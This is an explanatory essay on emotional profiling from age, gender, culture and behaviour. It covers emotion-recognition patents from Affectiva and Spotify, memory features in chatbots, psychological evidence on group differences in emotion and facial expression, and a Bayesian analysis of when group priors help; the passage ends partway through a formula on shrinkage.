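# Personal emotional profiling from age, gender, culture and behaviour

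## What is an emotional profile, and how does a system use one?

An emotional profile is a stored set of facts about a person, such as age, gender, culture and past behaviour, that a computer system uses to infer what that person feels. Engineers have proposed such profiles for cars, music players and advertising, and chatbots now build something similar from ordinary conversation. A frown or a flat voice is weak evidence of emotion by itself. Most people would say they read a friend's face better than a stranger's, and a system with information about a person might likewise infer that person's feelings more accurately.

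A profile might record that Maria goes quiet when she is angry, which is specific to her, and that she is a 60-year-old woman from Portugal, which is true of many people. A system that uses her age, gender and nationality to interpret her face may end up with an emotional stereotype, which is a generalisation about what members of a group feel, applied to one of them regardless of the evidence about her.

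### Whose answer counts as correct

Suppose Maria's nephew gives her a scarf for her birthday. She dislikes it, but she smiles and thanks him, and he is sure she loves it. Her felt emotion, what she feels, is disappointment. Her expressed emotion, what she shows, is pleasure. The perceived emotion, what an onlooker believes she feels, is also pleasure.

Anyone who trains or tests an emotion recogniser has to choose a "correct answer", or label, for each example. A self-report label comes from the person concerned, so Maria, if she is candid, writes "disappointed". An observer label comes from somebody who watches the video and writes "happy". A system that learns from observer labels and outputs "happy" is scored as correct, even though it is wrong about what Maria felt. An accuracy figure therefore means little until one knows who supplied the labels. If the observers share a stereotype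 about older women, their labels reflect it, and a system that reproduces the stereotype counts as accurate. Self-reports can also be wrong, since people misremember and are not always candid, but they are at least meant to record the felt emotion.

### From input to output

An emotional profiling system can draw on three inputs. The first is demographic data, such as age, gender and nationality, which the user enters on a form or the software infers from a voice, face or name. The second is a behavioural record of the person's clicks, gameplay, typing or driving over weeks or years. The third is a current signal, such as a facial expression or a message. The demographic data and behavioural record make up the profile, which helps the system interpret the current signal.

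*Personal Emotional Profile Generation For Vehicle Manipulation* (el Kaliouby, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that adapts to its occupants. It is a US patent application from Affectiva, a Boston company that develops software for reading emotion from faces. For example, Maria might be riding in the back of a self-driving car that has recorded her face and voice on earlier journeys. Software has turned her smiles and grimaces into estimates of states such as happiness or confusion, averaged them over time, and placed her in a category of people prone to fear. Today the car pulls away hard, and the camera records an expression that the software classes as concern. Without a profile, the car might not respond to mild concern. Because Maria's profile is that of a fearful person, the system treats her concern as the start of something worse, and the car eases off the accelerator.

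The output here is an action. The car doesn't show Maria the word "afraid", and she may never learn that it inferred anything, so she has little chance to correct the inference. The inventors also describe sending a profile to a whole fleet, so that if heavy traffic distressed a passenger in one car, the next car plans a route around it.

### One set of facts, three uses

The same stored facts can enter the calculation at different points, and a good deal turns on which. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a compact way to see it:

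P(emotion | signal, profile) ∝ P(emotion | profile) × P(signal | emotion, profile)

The left side is the probability that the person has the emotion, given the signal and the profile. The first factor on the right is the system's estimate of that probability before it uses the signal. The second is how likely this person would be to produce that signal if they had the emotion.

When the profile holds only group facts, the first factor is a group prior, which is the probability of an emotion that the system assumes for a group before it considers the individual's evidence. In an invented example, a certain frown is three times as likely from an anxious driver as from a calm one. If the system assumes that 10% of drivers are anxious, the frown raises the probability to 25%. If it assumes 30% for drivers under 20, the same frown raises the probability to 56%. A system that reports the more likely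 state would then label the young driver anxious and an older one calm, even though their faces were identical. The group prior matters most when the individual evidence is weak, because strong evidence would outweigh the difference between the priors.

An individual baseline is a person's own usual pattern, against which the system compares new signals. If a driver normally frowns twenty times an hour, twenty-two frowns reveal little, but the same count from a driver who normally frowns twice suggests that something has changed. This comparison needs no demographic facts, but it does need a history of the person's behaviour. It therefore fails on a user's first day, which is one reason designers use group averages for new users.

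A profile can also serve as context, changing the second factor, the meaning of the signal. A loud voice is weaker evidence of anger in a man whose record shows that he is hard of hearing. This is often the most innocent use of a profile, but group facts can enter here too. If a designer believes that people from some country smile when embarrassed, the system will treat their smiles as weaker evidence of happiness, even when they are happy.

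### What Affectiva claimed

Affectiva's application, filed in October 2018, covers all of these uses. The main claim is for a method of capturing facial images of someone in a vehicle, analysing them, categorising the result against that person's emotional profile, and controlling the vehicle accordingly. Further claims add options, including norms for the individual that serve as a baseline, with recommendations that depend on how far she departs from them. Another option is sensor tags for daylight, weather and traffic, which provide context so that the system can avoid mistaking a squint into low sun for a scowl. Two more claims cover norms for a demographic group and the use of a person's differences from those norms to refine her profile.

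In the demographic procedure, the system pools the responses of many members of a group to an event, treats the aggregate as the typical response, and uses this as the starting assumption for a new member. If her measured response differs, the system adjusts her profile. The patent application's long list of usable characteristics includes age, sex, marital status, religion, ethnicity, race and citizenship. The procedure relies on the premise that people who share such attributes "can potentially experience generally similar emotional responses to an event", an empirical claim that a patent application does not have to prove.

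This design is reasonable in principle, because evidence about the individual corrects the group's average. But the system still compares each person with their group. If the norm for Portuguese women of 60 is wrong, the system records Maria as unusual for her group, and it can then give her different recommendations from those who score near the norm.

Another claim links part of the profile to purchase intent. El Kaliouby and colleagues suggest that people whose profiles fall under "delight" may be disposed to buy flowers, that some profiles identify impulse buyers, and that advertisers could time an advertisement to the viewer's emotional state. A seller could also use the record that makes a ride gentler for a nervous passenger to find out when she is easiest to persuade. The inventors present the product as desirable because moods shift quickly and people often have difficulty describing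 their own.

Before the patent was granted in October 2020, el Kaliouby, Mahmoud and colleagues moved the individual's norms into the main claim of *Personal emotional profile generation for vehicle manipulation* (2020) and kept demographic norms and purchase intent as optional additions. Under US patent law, every element of a main claim is essential to it, so the granted method always includes the individual's norms.

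A patent is evidence of what a company wanted the right to build, so none of this establishes that any car on the road works this way. Affectiva lists about fifty patents in its portfolio by number and title, including the parent of this one, but doesn't state which of them reached a product.

### Spotify and the inferred listener

Spotify, the music streaming company, obtained a patent in January 2021 for a system that starts from much less information. *Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal* (Hulaud, 2021) describes a system that extracts information from a voice and the noise behind it, then picks media to match. The attributes it would extract from the voice include "emotional state, gender, age, or accent", as Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify’s latest invention monitors your speech, determines your emotional state* (2021) reported. The system feeds intonation, stress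 and rhythm into a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers the unseen states that probably produced a series of measurements. The model then assigns the voice a category such as happy, angry, afraid, sad or neutral. Pitch and vocal tract length give a rough age. The stated aim is to spare listeners the tedium of answering questions about themselves.

Affectiva's method depends on a history of the person's own reactions, with demographic facts as an optional extra. Spotify's method guesses the demographic facts from the same few words it uses to guess mood. According to Music Business Worldwide, the system uses both age and mood to choose a song but doesn't use one to infer the other. A designer could easily connect them, though, and an error about someone's age would then lead the system to use the wrong group prior when inferring their mood.

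Access Now, a digital rights organisation, protested against the patent in a letter to Spotify on 2 April 2021. *Dear Spotify* (2021) objects to emotional manipulation, discrimination against trans and non-binary people, a device that listens all the time, and a store of intimate data that would attract hackers and governments. Spotify's chief legal officer, Horacio Gutierrez, replied on 15 April that the company had never implemented the technology in any product and had "no plans to do so" (Spotify, 2021). He added that a decision to patent an invention does not always reflect an intent to put it into a product. People usually take a patent as a stronger sign of intent than that.

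The reply did not satisfy the critics. On 4 May a coalition wrote to Spotify, asking it to promise publicly never to use, license, sell or monetise the technology. EPIC (2021), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, counted over 100 recording artists, 69 non-profit organisations and 10 prominent individuals in the coalition. The coalition argued that Spotify could still profit if somebody else deployed the invention (Access Now, *Spotify, don’t spy*, 2021). Spotify did not answer by the coalition's deadline of 18 May. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since "no plans" describes a present intention and the coalition wanted a commitment about the future.

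### How common are such systems?

Despite these two patents, few emotion recognisers in the research literature seem to use personal facts. In *Sender Context in Contemporary Emotion Recognition Systems and Databases*, Vasilev (2026) searched for work since 2019 on "sender context", meaning facts about the person expressing the emotion, such as age, culture and personality. Only eight papers qualified. Datasets recorded more of this information than recognition systems used, and Vasilev found that fairness was overlooked in both.

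This review is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology. Its count of eight depends on one student's search terms and a partly automated screening, so it indicates that the number is small but may not be exact. The review also covers only published research, and companies don't have to publish what they build. Still, the gap between datasets and systems shows that researchers often have the personal facts but leave them out of their systems.

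### Chatbots that remember

The newest form of emotional profile is user memory, which was not developed to read emotions. A language model retains nothing between conversations by itself, so the service stores facts about the user as text and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later conversations. If these notes mention a user's age, her divorce and her trouble sleeping, the model interprets her next message in light of them. Researchers can measure whether this helps the model recognise her feelings more accurately.

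ChatGPT gained the feature in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes its successor, a background process that reviews past chats and writes an updated description of the user. OpenAI released a first version in April 2025 and a much stronger one in June 2026.

The best evidence on what such notes contain comes from the older list. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to a copy of their data. The histories held 2,050 memory entries, and for 96% of them the researchers found no request from the user to save anything. About 52% of entries held psychological information, mostly wishes and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of those, or about 7% of all entries. One of them reads, "User has been feeling lonely at times,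 despite having friends and family". Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive facts unprompted.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and again found that over 95% of entries were made without an explicit request. Both teams looked for trigger words such as "remember", so they would have missed unusually phrased requests. But the figure barely changed when Zaman and Hoque also allowed for misspellings and searched in four languages.

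This profile is better than a camera in one respect, because it starts with what people write about themselves. Dash and colleagues found 84% of entries directly grounded in the user's own words. Some of the rest were small inferences, such as turning a request for "bands like Nirvana" into a note that the user likes Nirvana. The bigger weakness is that entries go out of date. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits when it condensed them. The entry about loneliness carries the same risk, since a self-report from March is poor evidence of how someone feels in October. OpenAI designed the newer system partly to deal with stale notes, and its example is a note about a coming trip to Singapore that becomes a note about a past one. Software can look up the trip's end date, but it has no such date for a lonely spell unless the user mentions that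 it is over.

As of late 2026, the leading assistants differ in what they store and what they do by default. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. It also warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. The summary that users can inspect may be incomplete.

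Google's Gemini can draw on more behavioural data. In January, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced an opt-in feature that lets users choose which apps to connect. Google's current options include Gmail, Calendar, Photos, saved Search and Maps data, and YouTube history. If a user connects them all, a single product has what she has said about herself, a long record of what she searched for and watched, and the message she is typing.

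Anthropic's Claude has memory on by default for individual users, but does not save sensitive topics by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic says Claude saves notes under separate topics during the chat, and users can read, edit or delete them. The sensitive topics include health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. Affectiva's inventors proposed to build group norms from several of these attributes. It is less clear whether a note that someone has been feeling lonely would count as health information or as ordinary conversation.

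## How far do age, gender and culture predict what people feel and show?

Affectiva's patent application assumes that people who share an age, a sex or a nationality tend to react to events in similar ways. Psychologists have tested versions of this assumption for decades, and their results depend on which kind of difference they measure. Groups may differ in what their members feel, in what they show, or only in what other people believe about them. People hold strong beliefs about gender differences in emotion, but differences in what men and women feel are surprisingly hard to find.

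Much of the evidence comes from Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and her co-authors. Barrett is also a leading critic of the idea that each emotion has its own facial expression, so it matters where other researchers interpret the same data differently.

### What people believe about women and men

When psychologists asked people about 19 emotions, they believed that women feel and show most of them more often than men do. The exceptions were anger and pride, which they thought were more typical of men. Brescoll (2016, *The Leadership Quarterly*) found that effect sizes for the stereotype that women are more expressive are often two to four times as large as those for other common beliefs about gender differences in personality.

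The belief affects what people see. In the same series of experiments, participants rated photographs of adults whose expressions could pass for anger or sadness, and they saw the women as sadder and less angry than the men. Even when a woman posed unmistakable anger, they saw a mixture of anger and sadness. *Is Emotion Perception Altered by Gaze Direction Gender Appearance and Gender Identity* (van der Wel, 2024) found that people perceive anger faster and as more intense in male faces, and fear faster and as more intense in female ones. The different shapes of male and female faces seem to explain some of this, but ideas about gender identity also had an effect. Participants saw transgender male faces as angrier and less fearful than cisgender male faces, and the pattern reversed for female faces.

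People also explain the same expression differently depending on whether a woman or a man shows it. In *She's Emotional. He's Having a Bad Day*, Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009) showed participants emotional faces and told them what had happened to each person. The participants still judged the women more often to be "emotional" and the men more often to be "having a bad day". This error would be especially damaging in an emotional profile built from observers' labels, because the system would record a woman's outburst as a trait but could ignore a man's as a passing event.

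### Feelings in the moment and feelings from memory

Researchers have mostly studied whether women actually feel more than men by asking people about their emotions, and the result depends on when they ask. In *Are Women the More Emotional Sex?*, Barrett, Robin and colleagues (1998) had participants describe their emotional characteristics in general, then rate their emotions during daily life for a week (experience sampling). Women described themselves as more emotional than men did in the general descriptions, but the researchers found no difference in the averaged momentary ratings. *Sex Differences in Emotional Awareness* (Feldman Barrett, Lane and colleagues, 2000) cites an earlier study that followed people for two to three months and also found no difference from moment to moment.

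This result does not hold in every sample. *Real-life Psychological Experiences and Cardiac Autonomic Physiology* (2025) sampled the moods of people who had survived a heart attack in midlife. Over a week, the women reported more sadness, anger, anxiety, loneliness and distress than the men, and their negative moods varied more, though the sexes did not differ in happiness or calm. Heart attack survivors are not typical adults, and the women among them may have had harder lives than the men. But the study shows that momentary ratings can detect a gender difference, which makes the absence of one in the 1998 study more informative.

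Why would a difference appear in general descriptions if it was absent from the moments they describe? The psychologists Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore proposed an answer, which *Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things*, a paper on measuring emotion in extreme sports, summarises. People draw on four kinds of knowledge when they report an emotion, and they prefer the most specific kind they have:

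1. The current feeling itself, which nobody can store and retrieve later.
2. Episodic memory, from which a person can partly reconstruct a past feeling by recalling details of the event.
3. Beliefs about situations, such as the belief that holidays make people happy.
4. Beliefs about oneself, which include general ideas about one's own character and social stereotypes about one's gender.

If a researcher asks Maria at noon how anxious she is, she can report what she feels at that moment. If the question is about yesterday afternoon, she can remember the phone call that upset her. She probably can't recall such details from last March, and if asked how anxious she is "in general", she may answer from her idea of herself. If she has always heard that women worry more, that idea helps fill the gaps in her memory, while a man who remembers just as little would fill them with a different idea.

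The evidence for parts of this account is fairly good. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* cites work showing that people overestimate both their positive and their negative feelings when they look back, and this seems to be true of everyone. *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion* (Robinson and Barrett, 2009) reports three small studies, with 150 participants in all, which found that beliefs tied to self-esteem influence people's reports of emotion, an effect the paper calls semantic infusion. Experience sampling has problems too, because asking people about their feelings several times a day can change how they answer.

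A second explanation is that women's memories are richer, not simply more stereotyped. Feldman Barrett, Lane and colleagues gave 1,217 people in seven samples, six American and one German, a set of short scenes. In one, you and your best friend compete for a prize and your friend wins. Participants wrote how they would feel and how the friend would feel, and scorers graded only the emotional vocabulary. "I'd feel bad" earned two points, a specific word such as "sad" earned three, and a combination of distinct emotions earned four.

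Women scored higher in every sample, by 0.61 of a standard deviation on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about two times in three. In the three samples with a vocabulary test, general verbal ability did not explain the gap. Feldman Barrett and colleagues suggest that people with more detailed emotional knowledge build more detailed memories of their emotions. This could produce the 1998 result without any stereotype, though both explanations may be true.

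Either way, someone building a profile could mistake a difference in how people report or describe emotion for a difference in what they feel. An app that asks new users how emotional they are will record a gender difference that might disappear if it asked them how they felt at ten random moments. If women describe an event in more precise emotional language, software that infers feelings by counting emotional words could rate their feelings as stronger than men's.

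### When feeling and display come apart

On average, women might feel about as much as men but show more of it. Children can also be very distressed and show little of it. The most careful summary of the evidence on children is probably the 2013 meta-analysis by Tara Chaplin and Amelia Aldao. According to *Investigating latent mean differences in achievement emotions among Chinese secondary EFL learners*, it found that girls showed more positive emotion, anxiety, sadness and sympathy than boys, while boys showed more anger. *From Developmental Timing to Clinical Visibility*, a 2026 review of sex differences in development, describes such differences as small and warns against treating them as differences in emotional capacity.

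Adults too can show less than they feel, and women sometimes hide more than men do. *The Rocky Road from Experience to Expression of Emotions* (2021) examined reactions to sexism in about 240 people. Women's anger ratings averaged 5.62 and men's 3.85, contrary to the stereotype. Women also had a larger gap between what they felt and what they expressed, and the gap was no smaller for sadness than for anger. Sexism against women gives women more to be angry about, so the study is weak evidence about anger in general. It does show how someone who judges feelings by how people express them could underestimate women's feelings in particular.

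According to *Stereotypes of emotion in men and women*, the online notes to Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, women who express anger lose status and receive lower salaries, while angry men gain power and status. If women learn this and hide their anger, a profile built from observed behaviour will record them as calm.

A laboratory study, *Gender Differences in Emotional Response* (2016), seems to show the opposite. Women were more expressive than men and reported stronger arousal for most types of emotional material. Men's heart rates fell further, and the researchers concluded that men have stronger emotional experiences of angry and positive material. That conclusion depends on treating heart rate as a measure of experience, but heart rate did not correlate with what participants said they felt. The finding about expressiveness is better supported. Since women showed more than men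 in this setting but held back more in the other study's, "women are expressive" is a poor rule for interpreting a particular woman's face.

### How closely a face follows a feeling

These comparisons would matter less if a face reliably revealed anyone's emotion. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked, for example, whether angry people usually scowl (reliability) and whether people scowl only when angry (specificity).

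Reliability was weak. The review relies on a meta-analysis of 76 studies and 4,487 participants, in which the intensity of the expected expression correlated with measures of the emotion at .31 on average. People made the expected face in about 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. These rates were mostly better than chance, but angry participants, for example, usually did not make the expected scowl.

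Specificity is harder to judge because most studies don't report how often people make the face without having the emotion, and Bayes' rule requires that rate. If people scowl in 22% of their angry moments and in 2% of all others, a scowl is strong evidence of anger. If they scowl in 20% of other moments instead, perhaps because they are concentrating, it is very weak evidence. Barrett and colleagues give some striking cases, such as the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks, wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is reputed to be the sign of genuine happiness. In the first of two field studies, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters produced one, and all eight did so while interacting with somebody. Having an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

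Durán and Fernández-Dols published a stricter version of their earlier meta-analysis in 2021, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* On a scale where 1 would mean that the expression always accompanies the emotion, the average co-occurrence was .13 when they counted only complete expressions and .23 when they included partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression was .30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

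Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, accepted the numbers but disagreed with the conclusion drawn from them. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects reported across personality and social psychology. This is a fair objection to the claim that faces carry no information about emotion, but it is much less help in identifying one person's emotion. A correlation of .30 can be large enough to confirm a theory about people in general, yet it means that the strength of a feeling accounts for about 9% of the variation in the strength of the expression.

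Part of the disagreement outside psychology may come from how people learn what emotional faces look like. When researchers ask people to pose an emotion, the poses match the textbook expressions much better than spontaneous faces do. Barrett and colleagues suggest that such poses may reflect people's beliefs about expressions. Professional actors' expressions vary more. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021), actors responded to detailed scenarios covering 13 types of emotion, and only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent and distinctive faces. A recogniser trained on simple poses could therefore do very well on other poses while having learned little beyond how people conventionally pose emotions.

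Machine learning has not settled the matter, as Barrett explained in *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 30 November 2026). The article reports that in 2005 emotion software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. Nobody can check those figures against what the sitter felt. In 2020 a subsidiary of Canon fitted its Beijing office with doors that open when someone grins. This is much easier than what the emotion software attempts, because the doors only have to detect an expression, whatever the employee feels.

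### Culture and the rules of display

Culture can change the expressions people show without changing what they feel. Psychologists use the term "display rules" for learned conventions about which emotions a person may show, how strongly, and to whom. In the birthday example, Maria was following a display rule when she smiled at a scarf she disliked.

*Exploring Contextual Cues for Audio-visual Emotion Recognition* (Ataya, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave disappointing gifts to Chinese, Japanese and American children and recorded their faces. The Chinese and Japanese children kept more neutral expressions, while the American children expressed both positive and negative emotions more. Software that applied American expectations to the Chinese and Japanese children might well have missed their disappointment.

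Ataya's work, like Vasilev's, is a literature review for a bachelor's degree at Delft, so it is a guide to the research and not strong evidence by itself. It also covers a 1998 survey in which David Matsumoto and colleagues questioned over 600 people in Russia, South Korea, Japan and the United States. More individualist cultures emphasise self-expression, while more collectivist ones emphasise a person's role in the group. Participants with more collectivist values favoured tighter control of anger, contempt and disgust, which can disrupt a group, but looser control of happiness and surprise. People in collectivist cultures therefore do not simply show less of every emotion.

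Matsumoto's team measured those values with a detailed questionnaire, whereas anyone using a profile that contains only "Japanese" or "American" has to assume them. The survey also covered only the rules people endorse, which they don't always follow. Still, display rules are the best reason to include culture in a profile. They affect how much can be inferred from a neutral face, and using them doesn't require assuming that one nation is sadder or angrier than another.

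Culture affects the observer as well. According to a body of research on what psychologists call the in-group advantage, people read expressions more accurately when the person expressing them belongs to their own group. One plausible reason is practice, since people spend more time with members of their own group and learn their habits. This could distort observer labels if, for example, a company has American workers label videos of Indonesian drivers, even if none of the workers is prejudiced. (Racial bias in labelling is a separate problem.)

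### Are facial expressions universal?

The dispute over whether facial expressions of emotion are universal goes back to Charles Darwin. Its modern form began in the 1960s, when the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen set out to test whether people everywhere link the same expressions to the same emotions. If they do, a system could infer emotions from people's faces without knowing their culture.

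The universalists have a good deal of evidence. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* cites research in 27 countries that found significant agreement about which emotion each of six expressions shows. Barrett and colleagues, who argue against universality, report that students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States posed similar faces for anger, fear and surprise, as did students in Canada and Gabon. The poses were less similar for happiness, and least similar for disgust and sadness.

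Newer work has moved away from the six categories. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes an experiment across North America, Europe and Japan that used machine learning to analyze 45,231 videos of people reacting to what they saw. The experiment identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another. This suggests that faces may carry more information than six fixed poses can capture. The experiment also has the advantage of using reactions instead of poses.

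Students and internet users in these countries have seen many of the same films and emojis, so a stronger test needs people with little exposure to Western media. Agreement is weaker among such people. Ekman photographed the Fore people of Papua New Guinea in the 1960s and concluded, from his knowledge of each situation, that they made the expected faces. When other researchers showed the photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, the islanders chose the expected emotions no more often than chance. They reliably interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face, which Westerners call fear, as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) likewise found little evidence of universal emotion perception in two studies of a semi-nomadic people in northern Tanzania.

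Even these tests measure only how people perceive expressions. In 2019 Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured the spontaneous facial expressions of people in remote cultures during emotional events. Neither the central universalist claim, that people everywhere produce the same expressions when they feel the same emotion, nor its denial had therefore been tested in the most direct way.

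Some movements depend on local convention. A quick raise of the eyebrows means "yes" in Samoa, and Europeans and Americans use it to greet friends, but adults in Japan consider it an impolite greeting. It seems reasonable for a designer to expect some shared tendencies and many local exceptions, and to be least certain about the people researchers have studied least.

### Older faces

Several studies in Ataya's review found that observers recognise some emotions less accurately in older faces than in younger ones. In one of them, Ursula Hess and colleagues (2012) asked young adults to rate expressions on young and old faces, and found that wrinkles and folds made the emotion less clear. For example, a line between the brows can look like a frown when the person isn't frowning.

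Other causes affect the display itself. In 1991 Robert Levenson and colleagues gave 20 people aged 71 to 83 muscle-by-muscle instructions for making expressions, without naming the emotions, and they did worse than younger adults. Some of the loss may come from weaker control of the facial muscles, though the sample was small. Older adults also tend to display emotion less intensely. A 2018 study of more than 130 married couples, aged 23 to 85, found that older spouses suppressed their emotions more often in daily life, which is a reason not to assume that older people who show little emotion feel little.

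The observer's age may matter too. Some researchers report an own-age bias, in which people read faces of their own age group best, but others dispute whether familiarity explains it. If the bias is real, young workers who label video of older people will add their own errors to those that wrinkles cause.

These findings are some reason to lower a system's confidence in its reading of a 75-year-old's face, but no reason to assume that she is sad or calm. Comparing her face with her own baseline would solve part of the problem, because her wrinkles don't change from day to day.

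### Which differences are large enough to use?

Gender is seldom a useful prior for what someone feels, because differences between men and women are seldom both reasonably large and in the same direction across settings. Even among the heart attack survivors, where women reported worse moods, stressful moments made up 8.6% of women's reports in a day and 5.9% of men's. With no other evidence, a system guessing whether someone was stressed at a given moment should guess "no" for both sexes.

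Gender differences can be smaller still among children. *Emotional development among early school-age children* tested about 740 boys and girls and found no difference in emotional distress. Boys and girls differed by 0.02 standard deviations in how accurately they attributed emotions to others, and girls were slightly better at recognising emotions, by 0.17 standard deviations. The 0.61 difference in Feldman Barrett and colleagues' study is much larger, but it concerns how people put emotions into words.

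The direction of gender differences also varies between studies, so a rule learned in one classroom could be wrong in another. Girls in one study reported less enjoyment and more anxiety than boys when learning mathematics, but in research on learning English as a foreign language they reported more enjoyment and more anxiety. Few of these studies checked whether the questions meant the same thing to boys and girls. *Self-reported symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress in Portuguese primary school-aged children* found that boys tended to report more symptoms of anxiety and depression, whereas a survey of 1,655 children in Singapore found more among girls.

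Culture and age belong in a profile more than gender does, mainly as reasons to interpret a face differently or rely on it less. But facts about the situation may often be more useful than any of the three. Of all the features of social context that Barrett, Robin and colleagues recorded in 1998, only the sex of the other person brought out a sex difference in how much emotion people felt. Participants felt and showed more emotion with someone of the opposite sex, so a profile that lists a user as female would have missed this effect unless the system also had data on the sex of the person she was talking to.

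## When does a group average improve a guess about one person?

In principle, using even a small difference between groups should make a guess about one person slightly more accurate. How much more accurate depends on the size of the difference, the strength of the other evidence, and how much data the system already has about the person.

### Combining a prior with a cue

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and the rule becomes a single multiplication:

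posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the emotion in the person's group. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a cue, such as a raised voice. If angry people raise their voices twice as often as people who aren't angry, the likelihood ratio for a raised voice is 2 to 1 in favour of anger.

In an invented example, 52% of the men and 48% of the women in a meeting that has gone badly are angry, and a raised voice doubles the odds that someone is angry. For a man who raises his voice, the odds go from 52/48 to 2.17, a probability of 68%. For a woman who does the same, they go from 48/52 to 1.85, or 65%. Software that picks the more likely answer labels both of them angry.

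Suppose the designer believes that men in such meetings are usually angry and women usually aren't, and sets the prior probability of anger at 70% for men and 30% for women. The same cue then raises the probability to 82% for the man and 46% for the woman, so the software labels him angry and her not angry.

| Prior | After one cue | After two independent cues |
|---|---|---|
| Men, true: 52% | 68% | 81% |
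| Women, true: 48% | 65% | 79% |
| Men, exaggerated: 70% | 82% | 90% |
| Women, exaggerated: 30% | 46% | 63% |

A second, equally strong cue overcomes the exaggerated prior if it is independent of the first. A loud voice and a fast voice probably aren't independent, since excitement can cause both.

Of 1,000 women who raise their voices in this meeting, about 650 are angry, and software with the exaggerated prior mislabels all 650. Software that ignored gender would label all 1,000 angry and be wrong about 350. Using the true priors produces the same labels as ignoring gender, so accurate group data don't improve the guesses here.

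The true priors give men and women different labels only when the cue is almost worthless, with a likelihood ratio between 0.92 and 1.08. The exaggerated priors do so for any ratio between 0.43 and 2.33, and many facial cues may be that weak. A scowl, for example, has a ratio of only 1.1 if people scowl in 22% of angry moments and 20% of others. The gap between 68% and 65% could still matter to a system that acts only above some threshold, such as 66%, but few designers could defend a threshold that exact.

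How common an emotion is overall often matters more than how it differs between groups. Among the heart attack survivors, a cue twice as common in stressed people as in others would raise the probability of stress from 8.6% to 16% for women and from 5.9% to 11% for men, so "not stressed" would still be the better guess for both. A designer who started from 50%, perhaps because the software has two possible labels, would get 67% and label everyone with the cue stressed. That error is far larger than the error from ignoring gender.

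### How much a small difference reveals

Psychologists usually express a difference between two groups as Cohen's d, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Del Giudice (2022), in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities*, gives formulas that turn d into more intuitive quantities. They assume bell curves of equal width, and the two used here also assume groups of equal size:

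- share of variance explained by group = d² / (d² + 4)
- probability of correct classification = Φ(d/2)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. The second formula gives the chance of correctly guessing a person's sex from a score. An emotional profile needs the reverse, a guess about the score from the person's group. Suppose a system guesses that everyone in the higher-scoring group is above the midpoint between the two averages, and everyone in the other group is below it. Under the same assumptions, the formula also gives the share of these guesses that are right.

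| Difference (d) | Variance explained | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 66% |
| 1.63 (adult height) | 40% | 79% |

At d = 0.2, guesses based on group membership would be right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is a fair test case because Del Giudice cites a large synthesis in which psychological sex differences averaged 0.21. Even with the 0.61 gap in emotional vocabulary, one of the largest in the research on gender and emotion, only 62% of guesses would be right.

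Del Giudice objects to labelling small differences trivial by a fixed rule, partly because they grow at the extremes. At d = 0.2, about 3.6% of the higher-scoring group score more than two standard deviations above the other group's average, compared with 2.3% of the other group. That ratio of about 1.6 could matter to a health service deciding how many clinics to open. But it helps little in judging whether a particular person is extremely anxious, because over 96% of the higher-scoring group score below that threshold.

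Another reason is that small differences add up across many traits. No single facial feature reliably separates men from women, but observers who see the whole face identify sex correctly more than 95% of the time. This is a good argument against calling men and women nearly identical, but a demographic profile has to infer individual traits from sex, and sex explains only 1% of the variation in any one trait for which d is 0.2. Del Giudice also discusses noisy measurement, which can make true differences look smaller. A designer may therefore underestimate a group difference, though the software will usually have to use equally noisy measurements.

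### From the group's average to the person's own

On her first day with an app, Maria has given it her age, gender and nationality and nothing else. A month later it has a record of her moods, and the designer has to decide how far to rely on that record and how far on the group. The standard statistical answer is shrinkage, which pulls a person's own average towards the group's, and pulls harder when there are few data:

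estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × group average, where w = n / (n + k)

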